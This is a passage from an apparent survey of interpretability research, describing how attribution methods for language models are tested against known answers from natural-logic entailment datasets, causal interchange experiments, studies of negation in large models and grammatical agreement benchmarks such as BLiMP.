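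To show that such groups are unlikely to arise by luck, Geiger and colleagues consider a graph of $n$ items in which each pair has an even chance of a link. The expected number of fully linked groups of size $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-k(k-1)/2},$$

which for MoNLI is below $10^{-8}$ once $k$ exceeds 20. This is a low bar, because a useless location wouldn't behave like a random graph. If a vector had no effect on the output, any two correctly labelled items with the same lexical relation would pass, since the algorithm predicts no change for them. Half of MoNLI's items share each relation, so a vector that does nothing could yield a group of over a thousand. Geiger and colleagues rule out such groups by requiring some interchanges that change BERT's output, and they report many of these in each of the four groups. The number of output changes is therefore better evidence than the size of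 a group.

The largest group involves only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific words, so it isn't a random sample of the dataset, and BERT may have learned the algorithm only for certain families of nouns. The true extent could also be greater than 9%, because the search was not exhaustive, it covered only one location in full, and BERT may store the relation in different places for different items.

The 245 items are the ones for which there is direct evidence that BERT computes the lexical relation and then uses it. A useful experiment would compare attribution scores on these items with scores on the rest of MoNLI. If a method agreed with the semantic answer equally well on both, either BERT follows the algorithm on more items than the search found, or the method's agreement has little to do with how BERT works.

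### Phrase relations in MQNLI

The algorithm for MQNLI works up from single words through phrases to whole sentences, so it has many intermediate relations. Geiger and colleagues tested these one at a time, including the relation between the two object noun phrases.

For example, the base might be the pair "Every baker eats some stale bread" and "Every baker eats some bread". This is an entailment, and the premise has the more specific object noun phrase, "stale bread". The source might be "Some professor sells every book" and "Some professor sells every old book", which is also an entailment, but its premise has the more general phrase. If BERT stores the relation between the noun phrases, replacing the base's relation with the source's should make BERT process the base as if it went from "bread" to "stale bread", and output "neutral".

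For each model, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 items that it labelled correctly. At each candidate location, they ran interchanges on all 1,000 × 1,000 ordered pairs and, as on MoNLI, looked for the largest group of mutually consistent items. They counted only groups with at least one interchange that should change the label. They found a sizeable group for BERT for almost every relation in the algorithm. The groups for the BiLSTM, which had labelled fewer than half of the test items correctly, were much smaller.

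This fits the idea that BERT does well on MQNLI because it has learned something like the algorithm, though two architectures are too few to establish a link between accuracy and structure. The experiments also test each relation separately, so BERT may match the algorithm's object noun phrases on one set of items and its verb phrases on another. The results therefore don't show that it carries out the whole computation on any single item.

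Probes could read the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly all the locations tested, while interchanges succeeded at only a few. Interchanges worked best at the fourth-layer vector above the adjective in the premise's object. On the items where the match held, this vector carried a relation that depends on four words, the adjective and noun in each sentence. Geiger and colleagues report that integrated gradients gave high scores where interchanges succeeded and low scores where they failed. Integrated gradients and interchanges thus located the computation in the same places, but only interchanges identified what was being computed.

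### Changing the sentences instead of the vectors

A researcher can also test a model's reasoning by changing its input. To do this, Rozanova and colleagues built NLI-XY, a dataset that puts pairs of related or unrelated phrases into the same gap in a sentence. The sentences come from MED and HELP, and most of the word pairs come from MoNLI. Each item has separate labels for the monotonicity of the gap and the relation between the phrases, so a probe can target either one. The training and test sets share no sentences or word pairs.

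Researchers trained linear probes on the final-layer vectors of the two inserted phrases, for three models before and after fine-tuning on the HELP dataset.

| Model and training data | Probe for monotonicity | Probe for word relation | NLI-XY labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
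| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49.1% |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% |

A model that always answered "non-entailment" would get about 59% of the labels right, and neither model trained on MultiNLI alone did meaningfully better. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that models do better on these inferences when monotonicity is easier to read from their representations. RoBERTa's results support this, but BART's and BERT's fit less well. BART's accuracy rose by 19 points while its monotonicity probe improved by only three. BERT did worse than a model that always answered "non-entailment" would, although monotonicity was as easy to read from its representations as from those of the improved BART. BERT may have represented monotonicity but not the word relation, or it may have used neither.

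To find out what the models use, Rozanova and colleagues turned to the causal diagram described earlier. It separates the routes that go through monotonicity and the word relation from those that go through surface wording. They can't change monotonicity without also changing some words, so they compared two kinds of edit. One changes the correct label and the other leaves it alone. For each kind they measured how often the model's prediction changed,

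$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{(n,\,n') \in I} \big[\,y(n) \neq y(n')\,\big],$$

where $I$ is a set of items $n$ paired with their edited versions $n'$, $y$ is the model's prediction, and the bracket is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. A model that follows the theory would score 1 on edits that change the label and 0 on edits that don't.

For example, "There's a cat on the pc" entails "There's a cat on the machine", but "There's a cat on the tree" doesn't entail "There's a cat on the fruit tree". Replacing the word pair should therefore change the prediction. But if "students" and "first-year students" become "people" and "women" in "There are no … yet", the entailment survives and the prediction should too. Over more than 20,000 word-pair edits of each kind, the predictions changed this often:

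| Model and training data | Correct label stays the same | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 34.3% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 27.6% | 75.4% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 34.2% | 61.8% |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 26.8% | 76.6% |
| RoBERTa, four NLI datasets | 29.4% | 68.2% |
| InfoBERT, three NLI datasets | 29.1% | 67.4% |

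BERT changed its prediction about as often when it shouldn't as when it should. RoBERTa trained on HELP did much better. The probe results alone would have been misleading, because training on HELP made the word relation harder to recover from RoBERTa's representations (76%, down from 84%), yet the model responded more reliably to changes in that relation.

Rozanova and colleagues also kept the word pair and replaced the sentence around it. Models trained only on the large benchmarks mostly failed to change their prediction when the new sentence changed the correct label. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI responded no more to these changes than to ones that left the label the same. Training it on four large datasets brought its accuracy on SNLI to 94.9%, but it remained among the least sensitive models. RoBERTa and BART trained with HELP were the most sensitive, but RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell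 from 93.1% to 73.8%.

These experiments replace the whole surrounding sentence, so they don't show how much a single operator such as "no" matters. To find out what score "no" should get, a tester should change only the operator and keep the other words.

The measure has two other weaknesses. It counts changes in the prediction without checking which label is right, so a model that got every item wrong would have a perfect score. It also fails to detect the known shortcut of treating every position as upward monotone, because a model that did this would respond well to changes of word pair while ignoring operators. The earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, suggests that RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI may do this, and the model's poor response to changes of sentence supports that suggestion.

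### Training a model to follow the algorithm

If a model doesn't follow the theory, a researcher can try to train it to. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) turns the interchange test into a training method. Each training step performs the same interchange on the algorithm and the network, then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's.

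Their small example is a network that decides whether two inputs, $x$ and $y$, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.45x + 0.05y, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x + 0.5y,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. It gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. In the algorithm, one variable holds $x$ and another holds $y$, so we might expect $h_1$ and $h_2$ to play these roles.

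The network doesn't quite match the algorithm when we interchange values between inputs. Let the base be $x = 0, y = 1$ and the source be $x = 1, y = 0$. If we take the algorithm's first variable from the source, both variables are true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, $h_1$ is 0.45 in the source and $h_2$ is 0.5 in the base. Their sum is 0.95, so the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible interchanges fail in this way. A single training update corrected all six and left the network's ordinary answers unchanged.

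On MQNLI, the researchers trained BERT to store the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects, in its representation of the premise's verb. When they placed the relation in the sixth layer or later, BERT got nearly 100% of the labels right and matched the algorithm on nearly 100% of interchanges. They also trained a comparison model on extra sentence pairs, which they made by exchanging verb phrases in the text and labelling the results with the algorithm. This model also got the labels right but matched the algorithm on very few interchanges. It may still have stored the relation elsewhere, since nothing in its training favored that location.

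Interchange training may help a tester of attributions less than it seems to when the known answer is only a list of decisive tokens. Replacing a quantifier in an MQNLI pair produces another MQNLI pair with a known label, so any model that labels such pairs almost perfectly, including the comparison model, must already respond to the change. Interchange training helps more when the known answer includes intermediate steps, as a proof does, because the tester then also knows where in the network one of those steps takes place.

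A tester could also apply the same attribution method to both models, which give the same labels but may compute them differently, and see whether the scores differ. A method that did well only on the specially trained model might fail on ordinary ones, which haven't been trained to keep each step in a convenient place.

### Negation in larger language models

The models described so far are small by current standards, and researchers trained them specifically for NLI. In 2026, two groups studied how general-purpose language models handle negation, leaving the models' weights unchanged.

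Doan and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini on the task described earlier, in which the model decides whether a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" is true, false or undetermined. Their Polarity Composition Hypothesis is a small algorithm for this. Give a sentence the polarity $+1$ if it affirms an event and $-1$ if it negates one. For a statement with polarity $p_i$ and a claim with polarity $p_c$, let $m_i$ be 1 if they describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The algorithm computes

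$$m_i \, p_i \, p_c$$

and answers "true" for $+1$, "false" for $-1$ and "undetermined" for 0. The product $p_i p_c$ is the relative polarity, which shows whether the statement and the claim agree. It has the same form as the MoNLI algorithm's $rq$, so one score per token may again be unable to express it.

Doan and colleagues did not assume that a whole vector stands for one variable. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions within the vector, here 64 of them, and exchanges only the part that lies along those directions. If the columns of a matrix $B$ are the learned directions, the new vector is

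$$h_{\text{base}} + BB^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

They trained a separate $B$ for each variable and tested it on events that it had not seen in training. Each variable also had several control conditions, designed to catch directions that carry something else, such as the source's answer. The table gives the success rate in each variable's worst control condition, at the best layer:

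| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, before answer | Qwen3-8B, before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 13.3% |
| Polarity of the statement | 68.3% | 70.2% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| Relative polarity | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Same event or not | 88.4% | 90.7% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

The separate polarities are identifiable at the end of the claim but much less so just before the answer, while the relative polarity remains identifiable. We would expect this if the models combine the two polarities and then carry the result forward. By the final position, though, "the statement and claim agree" and "the answer is true" are equivalent, and Doan and colleagues say that their controls can't fully separate them.

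They also tested whether the variables work together. They started with a statement and claim about different events, where the right answer is "undetermined", then inserted "same event" from one source and a relative polarity from another. Qwen3-8B gave the predicted answer in 92.3% of cases where that answer was "false" and 98.5% where it was "true". Inserting only one variable produced the predicted answer in less than 3% of cases. With both inserted, the figures for Phi-4 Mini were 62.8% for "false" and 92.3% for "true".

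Directions learned from "did not" also worked for "never" and "failed to", which suggests that they track negation rather than the word "not". They carried over fairly well to 620 natural examples from MultiNLI, where inserting the opposite relative polarity reversed Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 91.4% of the time. But the hypothesized algorithm covers less than natural logic. It leaves out monotonicity, and given the statement "No one visited PlaceA", it labels the claim "John visited PlaceA" "undetermined" because the subjects differ.

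Zhou and colleagues asked whether a model handles a phrase such as "not a gas" by suppressing words related to gas or by constructing a representation of the whole phrase that promotes alternatives such as "solid". They tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, with and without negation. All six showed the pattern described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, registering the negation but often still preferring the wrong answer.

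To locate the cause, they let the last token attend only to itself and the first token, which has no content. This stops a layer from bringing in information from other words. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so those layers help to process negation. Doing it around layer 17 raised accuracy, because the attention there promotes words that are merely associated with the negated one. When they restricted attention from the best layer onwards, accuracy rose by 17 points in Llama, to 67.8%, and by 21 points in Mistral-7B, to 65.9%.

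Zhou and colleagues then translated the output of attention layers 10 to 18 into the words it promoted or suppressed most, and had another language model judge whether those words were related to the phrase. For over 80% of prompts, at least one promoted word fitted the negated phrase. For over 30%, at least one suppressed word was related to the thing negated. They conclude that the models use both construction and suppression, but mainly construction. With ten promoted words from each of nine layers, every prompt had 90 chances of a match, so the 80% should be compared with the rate for unrelated phrases. The lower figure for suppression may partly reflect that suppressed words are harder to interpret, as the researchers found when they examined individual components of the network by hand.

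Construction differs from the reversal in the MoNLI algorithm, because a model that turns "not a gas" into something close to "solid" may have no separate step that reverses a relation. A model predicts the next word in one task and an entailment label in the other, so it could use a different mechanism for each. Still, a tester who applies attribution methods to a large language model shouldn't assume that the model handles "not" as BERT seems to on part of MoNLI.

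### Can a flexible alignment match any algorithm?

Every interchange experiment relies on an alignment, a rule that matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. The alignment on MoNLI was simple, one whole vector at a fixed place, but researchers can choose much more complicated ones. A serious objection to these experiments is that if the alignment can be arbitrarily complex, a network can match almost any algorithm that gives the same labels.

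MoNLI provides an example. Suppose a model labels every item correctly but has an early layer that has not yet compared the two swapped words. Every item in MoNLI has a reversed copy, in which the premise and hypothesis trade places. The alignment can then be a lookup table that gives $r$ the opposite value by replacing the layer's entire state for an item with its state for the reversed copy. The copy has the opposite $r$ and the same $q$, so the model gives the opposite label, as the algorithm requires. Every interchange succeeds because the table supplies the lexical relation, even though the layer never computed it.

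The same table would support an absurd algorithm. Let $t$ be $+1$ if the two sentences have an even number of letters in total and $-1$ if the number is odd. The algorithm computes $u = rt$ and then outputs $utq$, which is the correct label because $t^2 = 1$. Reversing an item changes the sign of $u$ but not $t$ or $q$, so every interchange on $u$ also succeeds, which by this standard would be perfect evidence that the model counts letters.

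The obvious reply is to restrict the alignment, for example by exchanging a whole vector at a fixed location, as on MoNLI and MQNLI, so that the alignment cannot act as a lookup table. The researchers could still choose the location and search for groups of items, which is why the comparison with chance matters. A strict alignment can also miss an algorithm that the model uses but stores in a more complicated form. Any restriction is therefore an assumption about how networks represent information, and a negative result may only mean that the assumption was wrong.

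Testing on new items also helps, because a table made for one set of words doesn't cover others. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, since a sufficiently complex alignment could learn to work out lexical relations itself and then succeed on new words too.

Comparisons with other networks are more useful. If the alignment alone explained the results, the search should also succeed on a network that has not learned the task. On MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues ran the same search on the BiLSTM and on a BERT model without fine-tuning, and neither showed the structure they found in the fine-tuned BERT. In the 2022 training experiment, the comparison model gave the right labels but still failed most interchanges, so accuracy alone is not enough to pass the test.

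The alignments of Doan and colleagues are linear but learned, so their flexibility is between that of a fixed vector and a lookup table. To check that the models depended on the learned directions, Doan and colleagues scrambled the information along them, then did the same with an equal number of random directions. At the end of the claim, scrambling the learned directions did more damage by 36 to 60 percentage points.

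The alignment failed their most instructive check. They inserted a relative polarity taken from a statement and claim about different events into a pair about the same event. When the inserted polarity was the opposite of the original, the answer flipped in over 99% of cases, as predicted. When it was the same, the answer should not have changed, but at the end of the claim it stayed the same in only 11.0% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 13.5% for Phi-4 Mini. The insertion was flipping the answer almost regardless of the value it was supposed to carry. If they had tested only opposite values, they would have reported near-perfect success. Any learned alignment needs tests where the output should stay the same, as well as tests where it should flip.

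The objection doesn't apply to experiments that change the input words, because these need no alignment. They can show that a model responds to "not" and to the order of "plants" and "flowers", which is most of the evidence needed for a list of decisive tokens, but they can't show how the model combines them.

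## Known answers taken from grammar

Grammar is an easier source of known answers than entailment. Testing attributions on entailment requires a model that has learned that task, whereas a language model trained only to predict the next word already follows most rules of English agreement. Each rule determines which earlier word the model should rely on.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "A report about the Impressionists", after which a model must choose between "has" and "have". We can find the evidence by trying replacements, as with entailment. The correct verb is still "has" if we change "Impressionists" to "Impressionist", but it becomes "have" if we change "A report" to "Reports". The known answer is therefore "report", the head of the subject. "Impressionists" is a distractor, a plural noun right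 before the verb that would mislead a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun.

Even this answer is slightly incomplete, because "A" goes only with singular nouns and so also indicates the number. An attribution that gives "A" some weight could therefore be faithful. If the sentence began with "The", the noun would be the only cue.

### Explaining a choice between two words

An ordinary attribution for "has" covers everything that makes "has" a likely next word, including the fact that the sentence needs a verb. Most of this applies equally to "have". Yin and Neubig therefore proposed contrastive explanations for language models, which explain the difference between the scores of two words. Let $q_t$ be the model's output for the correct word and $q_f$ its output for the wrong one. If $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ blanked out, the contrastive version of occlusion (which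 they call erasure) is

$$a_i = \big[q_t(x) - q_t(x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q_f(x) - q_f(x_{\neg i})\big].$$

Suppose blanking out "about" lowers the outputs for "has" and "have" by 2.5 each, while blanking out "report" lowers "has" by 2 and raises "have" by 1. An ordinary explanation of "has" ranks "about" above "report", with scores of 2.5 and 2. The contrastive scores are 0 for "about" and 3 for "report".

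Contrastive gradient times input also subtracts the wrong word's score from the correct word's. The third method Yin and Neubig adapted, the gradient norm, sums the absolute values of the gradient's components. Its contrastive version therefore takes the gradient of the difference in outputs before summing.

A contrastive explanation depends on which word the prediction is compared with. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and ordinary gradient times input attributes the prediction mostly to "from". The contrastive version highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

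### Rules for finding the evidence

The sentence pairs in this test come from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. One sentence in each pair is ungrammatical, and the two differ in at most one vocabulary item. A program generated the sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for repetitive structure and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues accept that some sentences are odd, but point out that both members of a pair are equally odd. The repetition is a bigger problem for testing attributions, because it tends to put the evidence in the same place, and a method that favours that place will do well.

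Yin and Neubig chose eleven sets and wrote rules that find the evidence with a parser or similar tool:

| Phenomenon | Correct / incorrect word | Evidence under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Katherine can't help **herself / himself** | Katherine |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some **waitresses / picture** | respected |
| Determiner and noun | Phillip was lifting this **mouse / mice** | this |
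| Subject and verb | A sketch of lights **doesn't / don't** appear | sketch |
| Negative polarity items | Even these trucks have **often / ever** slowed | Even |

The rule in the last row is mistaken, for reasons explained below.

They tested GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. These are the mean reciprocal ranks, averaged here over all eleven sets:

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
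|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random scores get 0.57 for both models. Contrastive explanations do better in every comparison, but only contrastive erasure on GPT-Neo is far above chance. Chance is high because so few words come before the model's prediction. In "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", the subject is the only word before the verb, so every method finds it. Random scores get 0.85 on the set that includes this sentence.

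The averages also don't show that ordinary gradient times input did well on some sentences because it mostly marked the last word before the choice. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", that word is "this", which is also the evidence for choosing "mouse". On one set of such sentences, the ordinary method scored 0.98 for GPT-2 and the contrastive version 0.60. When an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, as in "those lucky guys", the ordinary score drops to 0.35, below the 0.41 for random scores, while the contrastive score is 0.48. The ordinary method's tendency to mark the last word also helps explain why, for most methods, the advantage of contrastive explanations grew with the distance between the evidence and the choice.

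Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The gain from contrast is small, and the experiment tested how useful the explanations are to people, not how faithful they are to the model.

Outside grammar, there is usually no rule for where the evidence is. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied contrastive attribution to language models' failures on realistic benchmarks, and two annotators had to classify what each attribution showed. They agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases from one of the benchmarks before they discussed and aligned their definitions, and on 88.2% of cases afterward.

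### Following the score through the network

Ferrando and colleagues kept the evidence rules but tried a different attribution method, ALTI-Logit. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. The score for the next word is a linear function of the final vector, so we can split the score into each layer's contribution. We can then divide each attention layer's contribution among the token positions it drew on.

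By the middle layers, though, the vector at one position contains information from several words. ALTI-Logit estimates the proportions and divides the credit accordingly. In one of the paper's examples, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the score for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6.$$

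A simpler version, Logit, skips this step and treats each position as if it still held only its own word.

Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the eleven BLiMP sets, because many of their sentences are like "Many people have hidden away", in which "many" and "people" both signal the plural. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for the smallest GPT-2 on the other nine, using contrastive versions of every method:

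| Method | Average of nine sets | Subject and verb, with distractor | Negative polarity items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Logit | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On subject-verb agreement with a distractor, ALTI-Logit almost always ranks the subject first. The researchers also found that the evidence tended to contribute less in sentences where GPT-2 XL chose the wrong word than in sentences where it chose the right one. We would expect this if the attribution tracks something the model depends on, and the comparison doesn't require the model to follow the rule every time.

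Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, proposed a method that needs less computation. It passes the model's final vector for each token through the output layer and takes the score of the word being explained. It then multiplies this score by the length of the token's input vector, since rarer and more informative words tend to have longer vectors. On five BLiMP sets, in almost every layer of RoBERTa, the method gave the evidence a higher total score than three competing methods did.

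Another of their results makes similar successes on this test less impressive than they look. The best match with the evidence came from using the score of the word "plural", which was not one of the words the model was choosing between.

Abbasi and colleagues suggest that this is because all five sets involve grammatical number. But a score for "plural" can't explain why a model preferred "writes" to "write", so a close match with the evidence doesn't prove that a method explains the choice. The length of the input vector alone also reached an average precision of 0.35, although a word's input vector has the same length in every sentence, whether or not the word is the subject.

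Abbasi and colleagues also ran deletion tests on the entailment dataset MultiNLI. For Llama 2, deleting the tokens that NormXLogit ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients and 0.42 for randomly chosen tokens. Most of the drop therefore did not depend on the ranking.

### Comparing ALTI-Logit with relevance propagation

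*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared ALTI-Logit with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Each sentence has between one and four distractors, such as "skater" in "The officers that love the skater smile". The six models chose the right verb 92% to 97% of the time, which they couldn't have done by agreeing with the nearest noun. For each model, the researchers scored only the sentences it got right.

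They tested two versions of LRP, which differ in how they treat attention. An attention layer multiplies a weight, which determines how much to take from a token, by a value, which is the information taken. If the product has relevance $R$, standard LRP assigns all of it to the value. The newer AttnLRP assigns $R/2$ to each factor and traces the weight's half back to the tokens that determined the weight. Neither split is uniquely correct, because a product is a feature interaction. The choice could matter for entailment, since a model might use "no" to change where later tokens direct their attention, and standard LRP would not credit "no" for that effect.

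These are the mean reciprocal ranks for the subject:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
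| Random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP is best on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal. It may be partly because ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the special token that opens every text in the Llama examples they inspected. If that token ranks first, the subject can't get a reciprocal rank above 0.5. A tester can't assume that the best attribution method on one family of models will also be the best on another.

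Small implementation choices also have large effects. Arras and colleagues prove that both versions of LRP are equivalent to gradient times input with a few changes to how gradients are computed. One of these changes treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant. On the smaller Llama model, the changes raise the score from 0.41, not far above chance, to 0.81.

An error in the known answers can matter as much. Ferrando and colleagues also used Wikipedia sentences, but Arras and colleagues found that Ferrando's group had marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a later clause. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score on the smallest GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81.

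The choice of measure can also make results misleading. Arras and colleagues tried counting a token as correct if it was evidence and had a positive score, or was not evidence and had a zero or negative score. The gradient method got about 4% on BERT because its scores are never negative, so it marks every token as evidence. Both versions of LRP also did worse than random scores. The sign alone is a poor test because a method can rank the subject first and still give small positive scores to other words.

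Whether models use the subject as the rule assumes is still an open question. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some causal evidence from Pythia-70m, a very small language model. The paper identifies an internal feature that is active on plural animate nouns and is partly responsible for the plural form of the verb that follows. Other cues, such as the determiner, may also contribute.

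### The mistaken rule for "ever"

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "anymore" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. In standard English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. The word that makes the item acceptable, here "not", is its licensor. Licensors are typically downward-monotone operators, so negative polarity is the only phenomenon in the BLiMP tests that is close to natural logic.

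Yin and Neubig's rule marks "even" as the evidence in "Even these trucks have often/ever slowed". The word appears in both sentences and is neither a negative polarity item nor a licensor, although they describe it as a negative polarity item that can appear only in the acceptable sentence. Deleting "even" leaves "These trucks have ever slowed", which is still ungrammatical because "ever" has no licensor. The correct known answer is therefore the missing licensor, which a list of tokens can't represent.

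Ferrando and colleagues used the same rule, so ALTI-Logit's score of 0.42 on this set isn't evidence against the method. Without the set, ALTI-Logit's average rises from 0.74 to 0.78, while the gradient norm's falls from 0.55 to 0.52. In Yin and Neubig's results for GPT-2, removing the set reduces the contrastive gradient norm's advantage over the ordinary gradient norm from 0.03 to 0.01. A high score for "even" could still be faithful if a model had learned to treat the word as a sign that "ever" won't follow, but semantics gives no reason to expect a model to learn this.

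A correct rule would use sentences that have a licensor and mark that word. In "Only the boys had ever", it would mark "only". The tester could apply the attribution method to the model's score for "ever" minus its score for "often", then do the same for "Even the boys had". The method should give "only" a higher attribution than "even". Since both words are in the same position, a bias toward early tokens wouldn't affect the comparison much.

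The rule also has to check the sentence's structure, because a licensor works only within its scope. A program in *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) does this. For a sentence such as "I don't think she ever lied", it starts at "ever", finds no licensor in the clause with "lied", moves up to the clause with "think" and finds "n't" there. The program discards sentences where the scopes of two licensors overlap, so a tester would have one clear answer per item.

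Their dataset has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, including 212 in English, and recent open models get 98% to 99% of the English pairs right. Reviewers checked a sample of 30 English pairs, chosen partly to include the models' strongest errors, and flagged 30% as lacking the intended contrast. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed such pairs.

Some licensors are not strictly downward monotone. Güven and colleagues also list questions, comparatives and superlatives as licensors, and "only" raises the presupposition problem described earlier. Polarity items also differ in what licenses them. For example, a question licenses "ever" but not "either". A tester who wants to stay close to monotonicity can restrict the test to operators such as "no" and "not".

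### Do language models connect "ever" with monotonicity?

A model could learn which words tend to come before "ever" without grouping them by monotonicity. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence of such a grouping in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. They used nine kinds of context. Each had a version that licenses "ever" or a similar item, such as "Every senator who had ever", and a closely matched version that doesn't, such as "Some senator who had ever". They counted all the licensing versions, including questions and superlatives, as downward monotone.

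A linear probe on the model's state just before the item distinguished the two versions with 97% accuracy. When the probe was trained without one kind of context and then tested on it, accuracy ranged from 66% for superlatives to 97% for determiners such as "no". The models therefore represent many of these contexts similarly.

To see whether the models use this information, Jumelet and colleagues compared the probe with the output layer. The probe is a vector, and the output layer has a vector of the same length for each of 50,000 words. They ranked the words by how closely their vectors pointed in the probe's direction. The median rank of eleven negative polarity items was 9, so the direction that separates the two kinds of context also raises the scores of these items.

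The probe might have learned only to detect places where "ever" can come next. The researchers therefore removed every sentence with a negative polarity item from the training text and trained new models on the rest. A probe still separated the contexts with 95% accuracy, so the models had learned the distinction from other features of the text.

In a final experiment, they removed these items from only one kind of context at a time. For example, the models had never seen "ever" after "rarely", but could have seen it after "not". The models still preferred the licensed version in 81% of cases with adverbs, down from 88%, and in 65% with conditionals, down from 80%. The drop means the models rely partly on familiar word combinations, but the remaining accuracy suggests they also generalise from one licensor to another.

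This makes the licensor a reasonable known answer, at least for models like these. But as Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the models can draw the inferences that define monotonicity. A model might accept "ever" after "no dogs" without being able to infer "No poodles bark" from "No dogs bark".

### From agreement to entailment

Contrastive explanation is easy to extend to entailment. A tester can subtract the score for "neutral" from the score for "entailment" and explain the difference, which removes anything that raises both scores.

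Entailment tests can use an operator that doesn't govern the swapped word as a distractor, just as agreement tests use a noun that doesn't control the verb. For example, "The man who is not smoking is walking pugs" entails "The man who is not smoking is walking dogs", and the entailment still holds if we delete "not" from both sentences. A method that gives "not" a high score here may be reacting to the word itself, provided the model isn't.

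Results on agreement are less informative about how a method will divide credit among tokens that jointly determine the label, because agreement usually depends on one word. If $s$ is $+1$ for a singular subject and $-1$ for a plural one, an ideal model's preference for "has" over "have" is $s$, so there is no interaction to divide. In a monotonicity inference, the label depends on the combination of the operator and the swapped words. A method that identifies "report" every time in agreement tests may therefore still split the credit between "not" and "flowers" in a way that depends on its baseline.

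Negative polarity items don't fill this gap, because one licensor is enough to make them acceptable. "Nobody left without any luggage" has two, "nobody" and "without", and "any" is still acceptable if we change "nobody" to "somebody" or "without" to "with". Entailment can depend on both operators. "Nobody left without suitcases" entails "Nobody left without luggage", but making either change in both sentences breaks the inference. If a model followed both rules perfectly, occlusion would give each operator a score of zero for the acceptability of "any" and a high score for the entailment, as long as the tester removed the operator from both sentences at once.

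## Artificial languages, logical tasks and planted cues

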